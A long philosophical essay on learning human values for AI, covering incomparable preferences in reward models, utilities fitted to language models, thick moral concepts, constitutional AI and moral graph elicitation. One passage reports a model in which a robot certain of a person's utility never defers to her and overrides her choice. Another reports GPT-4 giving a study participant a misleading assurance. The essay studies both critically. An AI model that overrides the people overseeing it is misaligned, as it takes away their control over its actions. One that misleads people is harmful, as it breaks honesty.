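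The obvious remedy is to let people answer that two options are incommensurable. Wang doubts this would work for large numbers of people, because they would need careful conceptual training to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from uncertainty. A small group of trained experts could make these distinctions, but they wouldn't represent everyone else.

Wang seems too pessimistic about indifference, since Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects seldom mistook it for a gap in their preferences. Wang's doubt about uncertainty has more support, because some subjects gave the same answer when they had a gap as when they only lacked information.

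### Three comparisons that don't fit

Repeated choices can reveal more than a single choice, which can't distinguish these histories. Suppose the job-seeker has a gap between the secure job A and the creative job B, and also between B and A+, which is A with a bonus. She chooses between each pair many times. When she has a gap, she picks at random. Between A and A+, she takes the bonus except for a few careless slips.

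| Comparison | How often the first job wins | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ against B | 50% | 66% |
| A+ against A | 95% | 79% |

No scores can match all three results. A and B each win half the time, so they need equal scores, and so do A+ and B. A+ and A would then have equal scores too, which means A+ would beat A only half the time.

If we have equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores give each job the right total number of wins. Out of 100 choices between each pair, A+ wins 145 of its 200 contests, B wins 100 and A wins 55. We can put B's score at 0, A+'s at d and A's at −d, because the results are symmetrical. A+ then has the right total if

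P(A+ beats B) + P(A+ beats A) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) + 1/(1 + e^(−2d)) = 1.45,

which makes d about 0.66. The predictions are wrong for all three comparisons, and collecting more choices wouldn't improve them. Nor would another formula, as long as equal scores meant even odds and a higher score meant better odds.

The scores rank A+ above A, so they don't reverse any of her preferences. But they also imply that she favours A+ over B, and B over A, by about two to one, and she has neither preference.

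We could notice this misfit only because we asked about the same three pairs many times. If each pair of answers gets one label, no pair can show an even split. The reward model then has to generalise from similar answers, and a gap looks like an unpredictable label.

### Weights that change from day to day

The misfit rules out one fixed set of scores with Bradley–Terry noise, but it doesn't prove that the job-seeker has a gap in her preferences. Suppose another job-seeker gives security a new exact weight each day, somewhere between 40% and 60%, and ranks every job by it, so her preferences are complete every day. Over many days, she prefers A to B half the time. If A+ is better than A by a fiftieth of a point, she prefers A+ to B on 51% of days, and she always prefers A+ to A. If she also gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, her record is almost identical to the one in the table.

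We could tell the two job-seekers apart by asking several questions on the same day. If the second picks B over A+ in the morning, she will also pick B over A in the afternoon, unless she makes a mistake. The first may pick B over A+ and then A over B, because she tosses a mental coin each time. But this test works only if the second job-seeker's weight stays the same all day. If it changes with every question, their choices alone may not tell them apart, and we would have to ask whether the second felt sure of each preference when she had it.

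### How forced choices come to look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues use weights that change with every question to model how someone chooses between incomparable options when she has to. She has two utility functions in mind, and combines them with a weight that varies a little around some usual value. They show that, if the weight doesn't vary much, her chance of picking x over y is roughly

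Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) ).

Here u is her utility at the usual weight, τ measures how much the weight varies, and d₁ and d₂ are how much higher x scores than y on each of the two utilities. Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and large positive numbers approach 100%.

This closely resembles the standard model of a person who has one utility function and makes random errors, except that the amount of error now depends on the pair of options. Suppose the two utilities are security and creativity. A is 4 points ahead of B on security and 4 behind on creativity, so |d₁ − d₂| is 8. If A+ is A with 0.2 more security, |d₁ − d₂| for A+ and A is only 0.2. An observer who assumed the person had a single utility function would find forty times as much noise in her choices between A and B as in her choices between A+ and A.

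Yet she has made no mistakes. Whenever one option was better on both utilities, she picked it, and she reversed herself only when the two utilities conflicted. The observer takes her for an unreliable judge because she had no way to say that she couldn't choose.

Benavoli and colleagues think this matters for whether a machine will accept supervision. In their model, a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to her. Suppose the robot is certain that acting is worth 10 to her and doing nothing is worth 8, and it expects her to choose wrongly one time in ten. Leaving the decision to her is worth 9.8 on average, so the robot acts. They prove that a robot certain of a person's utility will never defer to her if it regards her as error-prone. If she may report that options are incomparable, and the robot compares them on both utilities, then deferring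 to her is never worse.

The robot's certainty does as much harm here as the forced choices. When Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a person with one utility function and noisy preferences, a robot with only a best guess about her utility never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Their claim that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start because they force choices also seems a little too strong. Their own formula implies that forced choices retain some evidence of conflict, since a person's choices are least consistent when her two utilities conflict. A learner could detect that inconsistency, but it would need repeated or very similar comparisons.

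### Many annotators at once

Reward models usually learn from many people, so an even split can also come from disagreement. Half the annotators may firmly prefer A and the other half B, with no gap in anyone's preferences.

Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't reveal what types of annotator there are. For example, suppose half of one group ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second group, all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person labels only one pair, both groups split evenly on every pair, even though a third of the second group ranks Y first and nobody in the first group does. We would have to ask people to rank all three answers to see this difference.

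Raheja and Pochhi also say that people's preferences form cycles, because different features stand out in different comparisons. Someone might prefer X to Y for its accuracy, Y to Z for its clarity, and Z to X for its warmth. If people choose this way 70% of the time in each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the formula predicts an even split in every comparison. Munos and colleagues therefore drop the single score and look for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time against any alternative. In this example, that means giving each answer a third of the time.

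Pooled labels can form a cycle even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. So we need to know which labels came from the same person before we conclude anything about individuals from a cycle or an even split.

### How much can a reward model learn from the labels?

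Anthropic, an AI company, has released a widely used dataset of human judgments about which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict these judgments. From the text alone, every model scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Oprea and Bâra then also told the models how long each answer was, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the prompt. All ten models improved, and the best reached 0.84. They argue that the labels combine judgments about helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity into a single pick, without showing which of these decided it.

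That description of the labels is right. In Zhao's example, an annotator picks a cautious medical answer over a shorter one that lacks an important caveat. Her choice doesn't show how much she valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers she would prefer.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the missing reasons caused the poor predictions. Programs calculated the four extra features from text the models already had, and no annotator supplied a reason. The improvement therefore shows that the models had failed to use available information, which larger models might have used without help. Disagreement between annotators could also limit how well any model predicts their picks, even if they explained every choice. To measure what the reasons add, researchers would have to train one model on the picks alone and another on the same picks with the annotators' explanations.

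### Utilities fitted to language models

Some researchers now ask language models to make the choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

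They fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts that

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

The larger language models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

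The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the choices follow some order. It also limits how often the models could have had gaps and settled them at random. If a triple like A, A+ and B has a gap between B and each of the others, random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so such triples could make up no more than about 4% of the total. But a model that settled gaps by a fixed rule, such as always picking the outcome with more lives saved, would produce no cycles.

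The evidence about completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive and consistent answers as a sign of more complete preferences. But an agent that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences without being decisive at all. And a model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't indicate that two outcomes are incomparable for it. If it always chose whichever outcome came first, the researchers' averaging over both orders would produce an even split, exactly as if it were indifferent.

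Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that hadn't been used to fit them. This doesn't show that the models have complete rankings, because the choices of an agent with gaps could be just as predictable. If someone has gaps in 10% of pairs and picks at random there, a one-way utility, which respects every preference she has, will predict about 95% of her choices.

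The measure of fit can hide the problem too. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to 144 scenarios, asking about each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times. It took a good fit to indicate coherent preferences, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the observed choices. By that standard, the job-seeker's scores count as correct on the pair A+ and A, even though they predict 79% instead of 95%. On the other two pairs, they will be correct about half the time by luck.

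Thurstone's model can even fit her choices almost perfectly. We can give A an average utility of −1.16 and A+ an average of 1.16, each with a spread of 1, and give B an average of 0 with a spread of 100. Then A+ beats A 95% of the time, and B splits almost evenly with both. But this fit makes B's value very uncertain, when B is only hard to compare with A. We could rule out such a fit by adding B+, an improved version of B that beats B 95% of the time and splits evenly with both versions of A. No set of averages and spreads fits the choices among all four jobs. So researchers could look for gaps in language models' choices by improving outcomes of both kinds, even without allowing a third answer.

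A good fit also doesn't show whether a model will act on its ranking elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models then judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake.

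| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could produce better or worse work, and the judges could tell the difference, but offering outcomes that the models had ranked highly didn't reliably change the quality of their work. Perhaps the models didn't treat the sponsor's offer as real. Text about harmful consequences did affect their work, which is some evidence against this explanation, though training to avoid harm might have produced that effect even if the models weren't weighing outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations. The fitted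 utilities therefore summarise one kind of choice quite well and may predict some others, but they don't show that a model has goals it will work for.

### Is a local approximation enough?

A developer can accept most of this and keep using reward models. Zhao says we should read the Bradley–Terry model as a "local approximation" to a complicated process of giving feedback. The score stands for whatever the annotators cared about when they compared these particular answers to these prompts. It can be useful without measuring human values, just as a flat map of a town is useful even though the earth is round.

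This is a good defence of the method as engineering. A reward model can help a language model write clearer and safer answers even if no single number represents what clarity and safety are worth. The penalty for moving too far from the original language model also helps here by keeping new answers close to the kind that annotators have compared. But the defence doesn't extend to preferentism, which claims much more.

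Learning values from comparisons also depends on staying close to the training data. Two people like Nora and Felix can agree on every option in that data but disagree about the next one. Raheja and Pochhi describe how the reward model's scores keep rising as training moves a language model further from where it started, while the true quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

Even among options that annotators have compared, training can magnify an error. Suppose a language model is at first equally likely to give each of three answers to a prompt, A, B and A+, and its developers train it with the scores from the table, −0.66, 0 and 0.66. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model gives A+ 56% of the time, B 29% and A 15%. If β is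 0.1, it gives A+ 99.9% of the time and hardly ever gives B, even though the annotators picked B over A+ in half of their comparisons.

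## Can AI systems learn thick concepts?

When an annotator picks one answer over another, we can't tell whether she thought it was kinder, clearer or just shorter. If comparisons leave out what people mean by kindness, perhaps a system could learn what kindness is and then judge answers that nobody has compared.

### Values as features

An older idea treats each value as a measurable feature, as we did when we scored jobs for security and creativity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that value learning then means learning these features. Once a system can score answers for helpfulness and honesty, it only has to learn how much weight people give to each.

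Alignment researchers mostly assume that values can be measured. Of the 94 papers that Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 90% treated values as measurable, although 79% never said what they meant by values. The reviewers judged that 66% of the papers described values thinly and 3% thickly. We shouldn't rely much on the 3% figure, because pairs of reviewers agreed about thickness only 53% of the time, compared with 89% for measurability. The reviewers also counted a description as thick if it placed values in a social context, which is closer to Geertz's thick description than to Williams's thick concepts.

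Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that features are too simple a model of many evaluative concepts. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what its field already knows, so the same paper might be novel in 1950 but not today. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action helped them do it. We can't make either judgment from the paper or the action alone. They suggest modelling each evaluative concept as a procedure that carries out steps like these, and only then weighing the results against each other.

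This is a good objection to simple features, but a utility function could still use the result of such a procedure. If a program computed a reliable score for helpfulness, we could give that score a weight like any other. Novelty and helpfulness are also fairly easy cases. We can tell that somebody helped a burglar open a safe without deciding whether the burglary was a good idea. But on Elstein and Hurka's analysis, we must decide whether the burglar's goal was worth the risk before we can tell whether he was courageous, so a procedure for courage would need a step that makes this evaluation.

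### Can a proxy stand in for a value?

Ruth Chang thinks AI design goes wrong by leaving out evaluative steps. She says in The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) that machine-learning algorithms are "systematically designed to achieve evaluative ends through non-evaluative criteria". Her examples of such ends include finding the best candidate for a job and setting a reasonable prison sentence.

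Chang developed the argument in a February 2025 talk, described in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. A company that wants the best candidate might use an algorithm that looks for CVs like those of its current staff. This may work for a while, but the algorithm will mark down good applicants who differ from the company's past hires. Chang uses the term "values proxy" for the underlying assumption that we can achieve an evaluative end in a wide range of circumstances by pursuing something non-evaluative instead. She argues that such proxies must eventually fail because of the nature of values, even if they work well in the short term.

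*Against Proxy* describes one simple way this can happen. A proxy may respond to only some of the features that matter, usually the ones easy to measure. Step count is a reasonable proxy for health among office workers who sit too much. But it gives the same score to two people who walk equally far, even if one has a broken bone in her foot and should be resting.

We could add more features to step count, such as injuries, sleep and blood pressure. But Chang claims that no non-evaluative proxy would be good enough across different circumstances, which is much stronger than claiming that step count isn't. If thick concepts are shapeless, she is right about them, because there is no non-evaluative pattern for a proxy to match. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that learners must pick up some descriptive pattern, then a complicated enough proxy could work, even if nobody could write it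 down. Her conclusion therefore depends on whether thick concepts are shapeless, which the hiring example doesn't settle.

Her charge also fits some systems better than others. An algorithm that compares CVs has no access to anyone's idea of a good colleague, but a language model learns from a great deal of writing in which people call one another generous, spiteful or tactless and explain why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that such models have picked up at least an approximate understanding of many evaluative concepts, but think the models still combine concepts poorly.

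### Moral concepts inside language models

When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept. Two recent studies did this for the concepts in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and sometimes liberty.

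Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Their method went roughly like this:

1. They expanded a published set of moral scenarios to about 200 for each of the five foundations, and added a similar number about social conventions.
2. They averaged a model's activations for the scenarios about care and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they treated as the model's direction for care. They did the same for the other foundations.
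3. They gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activations pointed in the matching direction.
4. They added a direction to the model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire, to see whether its answers would change.

In all seven base models, which have learned only to predict text, posts about each foundation pointed further in its direction than baseline posts about social conventions did, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a post about the foundation would outscore a baseline post about 55% of the time at the smallest gap and 69% at the largest, compared with 50% by chance. These figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The models therefore distinguish the foundations from social convention, but fairly weakly in some cases.

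The questionnaire gave clearer results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's answers shifted roughly in proportion to how much of the direction the researchers added. This is good evidence that the directions affect what the models write, but a model that endorses more statements about care hasn't necessarily become better at recognising care.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied three smaller base models from the OLMo family. For each of six moral foundations, it used 40 pairs of sentences, matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe for each foundation learned a weighted sum of the model's activations that separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on no more than 16 test sentences.

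The weights of each probe also define a direction, and the study's main question was how these directions relate. This was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, while six directions for non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013. The model therefore seems to represent several distinct kinds of moral concern that have something in common. That might be emotional charge rather than morality, and Reblitz-Richardson names an experiment that could distinguish the two but didn't run it.

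Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions showed no sign of this. However, there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of arising by luck. Stronger evidence came from a program that sorted the activations for moral sentences into clusters without using the labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers who look for the foundations in these models can find them, but the models don't seem to organise moral text mainly by foundation.

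Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from a second, independent set of scenarios. The two sets' directions for the same foundation had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. That is well above chance, since random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But if the two care directions each captured a model's whole concept of care, we would expect them to be much more similar. Noise may explain part of the difference, because the second set had only five scenarios per foundation.

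### Recognising a subject and applying a concept

A model that can classify a text as being about care and harm may still fail to identify whether an act was cruel. A surgeon who operates without anaesthetic and a torturer both cause terrible pain, so stories about either would fall under care and harm. A good test of cruelty would include both, along with someone who painlessly destroys another person's talent. A test of courage would include the Spartans at Thermopylae and the man who risks his life for a nickel. Neither probing study included such a test.

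*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked eight models to arrange 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions. Several models sorted them by whether they were positive or negative, while others separated a person's character from justice in the world, or what is permissible from what is obligatory. These are all sensible ways to describe moral vocabulary, but describing how words are related is a different skill from applying them, and many people who could define tact well are not tactful.

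A better test would have the model apply thick words to unfamiliar cases and compare its verdicts with those of people who use the words confidently. Its designers would also have to specify which people, as Elstein and Hurka's example of nepotism shows. Communities that disagree about how far a parent may favour her own child will also disagree about which parents are nepotistic. A model that has learned one community's standard will make mistakes in another, even if it applies that standard correctly.

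Yu and colleagues mention evidence that training mainly on English text shifts models towards the values of Western, educated and industrialised societies. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed didn't say which group's values an AI system should follow.

### Is it only mimicry?

A model that appears to grasp moral concepts may only be imitating moral talk. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, and other work in which models' judgments about particular cases didn't match the principles they stated. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, warns that the results are sensitive to how researchers word a prompt and what else it contains. A model may also have seen the test questions during training.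 Both probing studies, for example, drew on moral scenarios published in 2015.

People's approval of a model's moral advice doesn't show whether the model has learned thick concepts either. Yu and colleagues mention a study in which people thought a model's advice was at least as good as a professional ethicist's. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such ratings are evidence of how people evaluate a model's outputs, not of moral understanding in the model.

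Yu and colleagues found organised moral concepts inside the models, and they think this counts against mimicry. However, even a model that only imitates people would need organised concepts to do it well. To predict what an admirer of loyalty will write next, it has to distinguish loyalty from fairness in some way.

Imitation doesn't rule out competence either. Williams's anthropologist learns the word "chaste" without admiring chastity. She is in a sense imitating the people who use the word, but she also knows how to apply it to new cases.

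Inconsistency is a more serious problem. Suppose a model calls a remark cruel, but calls it only blunt when someone describes the same facts in different words. At least one of its answers must depend on something other than whether the remark was cruel. People also change their answers when researchers reword a question, as the students did when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. A fair experiment would therefore give models and people the same rewordings and compare how consistent their answers were.

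### Would success refute shapelessness?

Suppose a language model passed every such test and could judge tact in new situations as reliably as a tactful person. This might seem to show that tact has a neutral pattern after all, since a computer program has detected it.

McDowell's argument doesn't show that AI systems can't learn thick concepts. He claimed that nobody could learn to apply a thick concept by looking only for neutral features, but a language model learns from the writing of people who already have the concept and who use words like "thoughtful" and "crass" to describe their neighbours. If it succeeds, it may have picked up the evaluative outlook that McDowell thought a learner needs.

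The directions that the probing studies found don't show otherwise. Each direction is a simple pattern in a space of activations, but training on human writing created that space. The same pattern may be hopelessly complicated when described in terms of who said what to whom. Similarly, "all these acts are tactful" is a simple description of acts that have nothing else in common.

A fairer test would require a system that had never encountered evaluative language. We could describe thousands of acts in neutral terms, label each one "tactful" or "not tactful", and see whether the system could classify unfamiliar kinds of case. If it did as well as people, that would be strong evidence against McDowell's claim about outsiders. If it did well on familiar kinds of case and badly on new ones, that would be some evidence for shapelessness, though the system might just have needed more examples.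 The experiment would be very hard to run, because whoever writes the descriptions has to choose which facts to mention, and she may use her own sense of tact to choose them.

A developer doesn't need to settle this. A model that can learn tact only from tactful people can still learn it, as children do. But the developer would then have no neutral specification to check the model against, so people who understand tact would have to judge whether the model had learned it correctly.

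### Values written as text

Developers can also put thick words directly into a model's instructions. Anthropic trains models on a written list of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues call this approach values-as-text. A typical principle is that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone can read such a principle and suggest a change, which is hardly true of a reward model.

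Edelman and colleagues object that a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't fix what its words mean or how they are related. In their example, a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give her the answers, which would help her pass; refuse, which would help her learn; or explain the ideas without giving the answers, which would do some of both. The principle doesn't specify which kind of help matters, or how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity, so the model has to interpret it afresh each time.

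They think this makes such systems hard to repair. If a model gives harmful advice, its developers can't easily tell whether it misunderstood "helpful", misunderstood "safe", or combined the two badly. If they add an instruction to be safe, the model may start to refuse all medical questions. Developers also can't infer how a model will behave with three principles from how it behaves with two.

Principles can be even less clear when members of the public help write them. One such exercise produced "The AI should be fun", which gives very little guidance. Other exercises collect slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered view about children's welfare or just a political allegiance.

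*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument by comparing these principles with laws. Ambiguity can enter when people write a rule and again when someone interprets it, and it then passes into the training signal. In constitutional AI, a language model uses a principle to compare pairs of answers, and developers use its judgments in place of human labels. If "harmless" could reasonably mean two things, the model may apply one meaning in some comparisons and the other elsewhere.

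This method also leaves out the reasons for each verdict, just as human choices do. The principle may contain a thick word, but the verdict records only that one answer was judged better than another.

The obvious reply to Edelman and colleagues is that people also have to interpret words like "helpful". A school may tell its teachers to be kind without defining kindness, and most will know that this doesn't mean giving everyone full marks. Definitions wouldn't remove the need for judgment, because somebody has to interpret the words in them. This was part of Wittgenstein's point about rules. If thick concepts are shapeless, no set of neutral definitions could fully capture them, and a document that relies on the reader's judgment is the best we can hope for.

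This seems right, and it weakens the complaint that text offers no guarantee of consistency, because teachers offer no such guarantee either. But the exam example shows only that models could interpret "helpful" erratically. To find out whether they do, we would have to ask them about the same kind of case many times.

But teachers have more than the word "kind" to guide them. They have seen colleagues praised and criticised for how they treated pupils, and they can ask what the school decided last time. Edelman and colleagues themselves exempt law from their criticism because it comes with precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles. Developers could add some of this to their documents, for instance by recording how they decided difficult cases and why. If Elstein and Hurka are right, they could also spell out some relations between values, such as that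 a risk is courageous only if it serves a goal worth the risk.

Developers have more reason than a school to do this, because a teacher who misunderstands kindness affects only her own pupils, while a model may repeat the misunderstanding in millions of conversations. Edelman and colleagues mention automated moderators that ban members of minorities for using slurs they have reclaimed. Whether such a word is abusive depends on who says it to whom, and a person who understood why abuse is wrong would usually see the difference. That difference isn't spelled out in a rule against abusive language, so the moderator must learn it some other way.

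## Can values be elicited together with their reasons?

People can usually say something about why they prefer one option to another, so researchers could ask for their reasons as well as their choices. To use the answers, an AI system needs a format for storing reasons and a way to derive preferences from them. It also needs a way to handle cases where the reasons don't produce a ranking.

### Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide

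Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages:

1. *Evaluate.* A separate procedure for each evaluative concept scores or ranks the options.
2. *Commensurate.* Another procedure trades the results off against each other where the person does so, and leaves options unranked where she doesn't. It may also record why she made a particular trade-off.
3. *Decide.* A third procedure chooses an action that fits the resulting preferences, even if they have gaps.

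The job-seeker might judge security by the contract and the employer's finances, and creativity by how much of the work she would decide herself. As before, A scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, and B scores 4 and 7. At the second stage, she accepts any weight on security from 40% to 60%, so the model does not rank A against B, but it still ranks A+ above A. At the third stage, she may take either A or B.

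Suppose she then learns that she is going to have a child, and now accepts only weights from 60% to 80%. A scores 6.0 to B's 5.2 at 60%, and 7.0 to 4.6 at 80%, so she prefers A. A preference ordering would show only that she now prefers A. The three-stage model also shows that her trade-off has changed but her view of the two jobs hasn't, so we can predict that she will lean towards security in other choices too. If she had instead ruled out B because its manager rewrites everybody's work, we would expect her to rank other jobs as before.

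The second stage needn't use weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that it could always put one value first, or maximise one value while keeping another at or above a minimum. If the job-seeker required a security score of at least 5 and then maximised creativity, she would choose A, but lowering the minimum to 4 would change her choice to B.

It is harder to use the model to infer her reasons from her choices. If she takes A, she may think B isn't very creative, or she may not care much about creativity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may reveal too little, and suggest using language models to supply a rough understanding of the concepts.

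The order of the stages is also a problem for some thick concepts. In Elstein and Hurka's example of nepotism, we have to trade off a child's happiness against a stranger's before we can apply the concept, so part of the second stage has to come before the first. The model could allow for this by letting one procedure call another, but then it would no longer keep evaluations separate from trade-offs.

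Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a description of how people decide and as part of a research agenda, not as a tested theory. They don't claim that people always go through the three stages, because habit often replaces them.

### Values as things people attend to

Moral graph elicitation has gone further, because its designers have tried it on people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reveals anything about what you value in friendship.

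In one approach, the criteria a person attends to when choosing are called "attentional policies", and a value is a set of non-instrumental ones that people often use together. Each value is written on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Three people who say they value honesty might have three different cards. The first person attends to doubts about her own claims, the second to ways a listener could misunderstand him, and the third to whether her words match what she feels.

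The cards are more specific than a principle such as "be helpful", but somebody still has to interpret them. On one card, ChatGPT is supposed to look for signs of genuine curiosity, which is hard to do without knowing what genuine curiosity is. So the cards don't replace thick concepts with neutral features.

The restriction to non-instrumental criteria can also hide how values are connected. Someone who is honest only because honesty enables trust doesn't value honesty in Taylor's sense, so she should end up with a card about trust. But that card may not mention honesty, and then the record omits the connection between the two. This was one of the connections that Edelman and colleagues criticised preference orderings for leaving out.

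### The interview

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans online, who were representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that somebody might put to ChatGPT:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
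- Somebody asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then asked what ChatGPT should consider when it replied. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a card, which the participant could correct. About 97% of participants reached the card stage, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

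This procedure requires a view about what counts as a value. In an online discussion, Klingefjord defended restricting what counts by saying most people would agree that preferring brownies to cookies isn't a value in the way honesty is, because it has little to do with how you want to live. That is a good reason to exclude a taste for brownies, but the restriction also excludes things that matter much more to people.

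The paper includes the full transcript of one interview about abortion. The participant first said that the baby has a soul and that the girl would be committing murder by having an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues classify such statements as ideological, meaning they aim to justify one social order over another. After asking several questions about the participant's own life, GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned her own values and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She then accepted it, but "only with fellow Christians".

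The printed card leaves out her condition, and GPT-4's assurance was misleading because the trial was meant to find values for ChatGPT to use with the public. The card also omits her belief that abortion is murder, which explains her advice to the girl better than anything on the card. We can exclude a taste for brownies without taking sides on a moral question, but a belief about who has a soul is neither a taste nor merely a slogan, even if it doesn't fit a format designed for things people attend to.

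### From cards to a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 values. To relate these values, they counted one as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second there. This might be because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other things that matter.

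GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

For example, participants agreed that a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and tries to awaken curiosity has become wiser about motivation. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and awakening curiosity seemed the better way to reach it. Participants found no such relation between awakening curiosity and creating a healthy family environment, so the graph does not rank those two.

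About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, 75% said they had gained respect for other participants, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison trials, each with 300 people, on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Moral graph elicitation did better on every relevant question. These results are good evidence that people prefer an interview to voting on statements, but weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because people can also recognise themselves in a description that would suit almost anyone.

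One result is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In one description, 89% of participants agreed that their value's position was fair after seeing it beside one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise. In the other, people whose value was judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own in 89% of cases. These claims differ, because a person can accept that they lost a vote fairly and still think they were right.

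Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the values apply beyond the questions they came from. Participants chose cards that seemed wise to use for their question, and they chose cards from the other two questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values generalise. But the result would be the same if the cards were too vague to suit one question more than another. A program had also already limited the choice to cards that resembled the participant's own.

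### Does the interviewing model shape the answers?

GPT-4 asked the questions, worded the cards and wrote the stories, so it could have influenced the result at each step. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and they had instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. To measure the effect, researchers could write an equally persuasive story in which a parent gives up curiosity for discipline, and see how many people think that parent has become wiser too.

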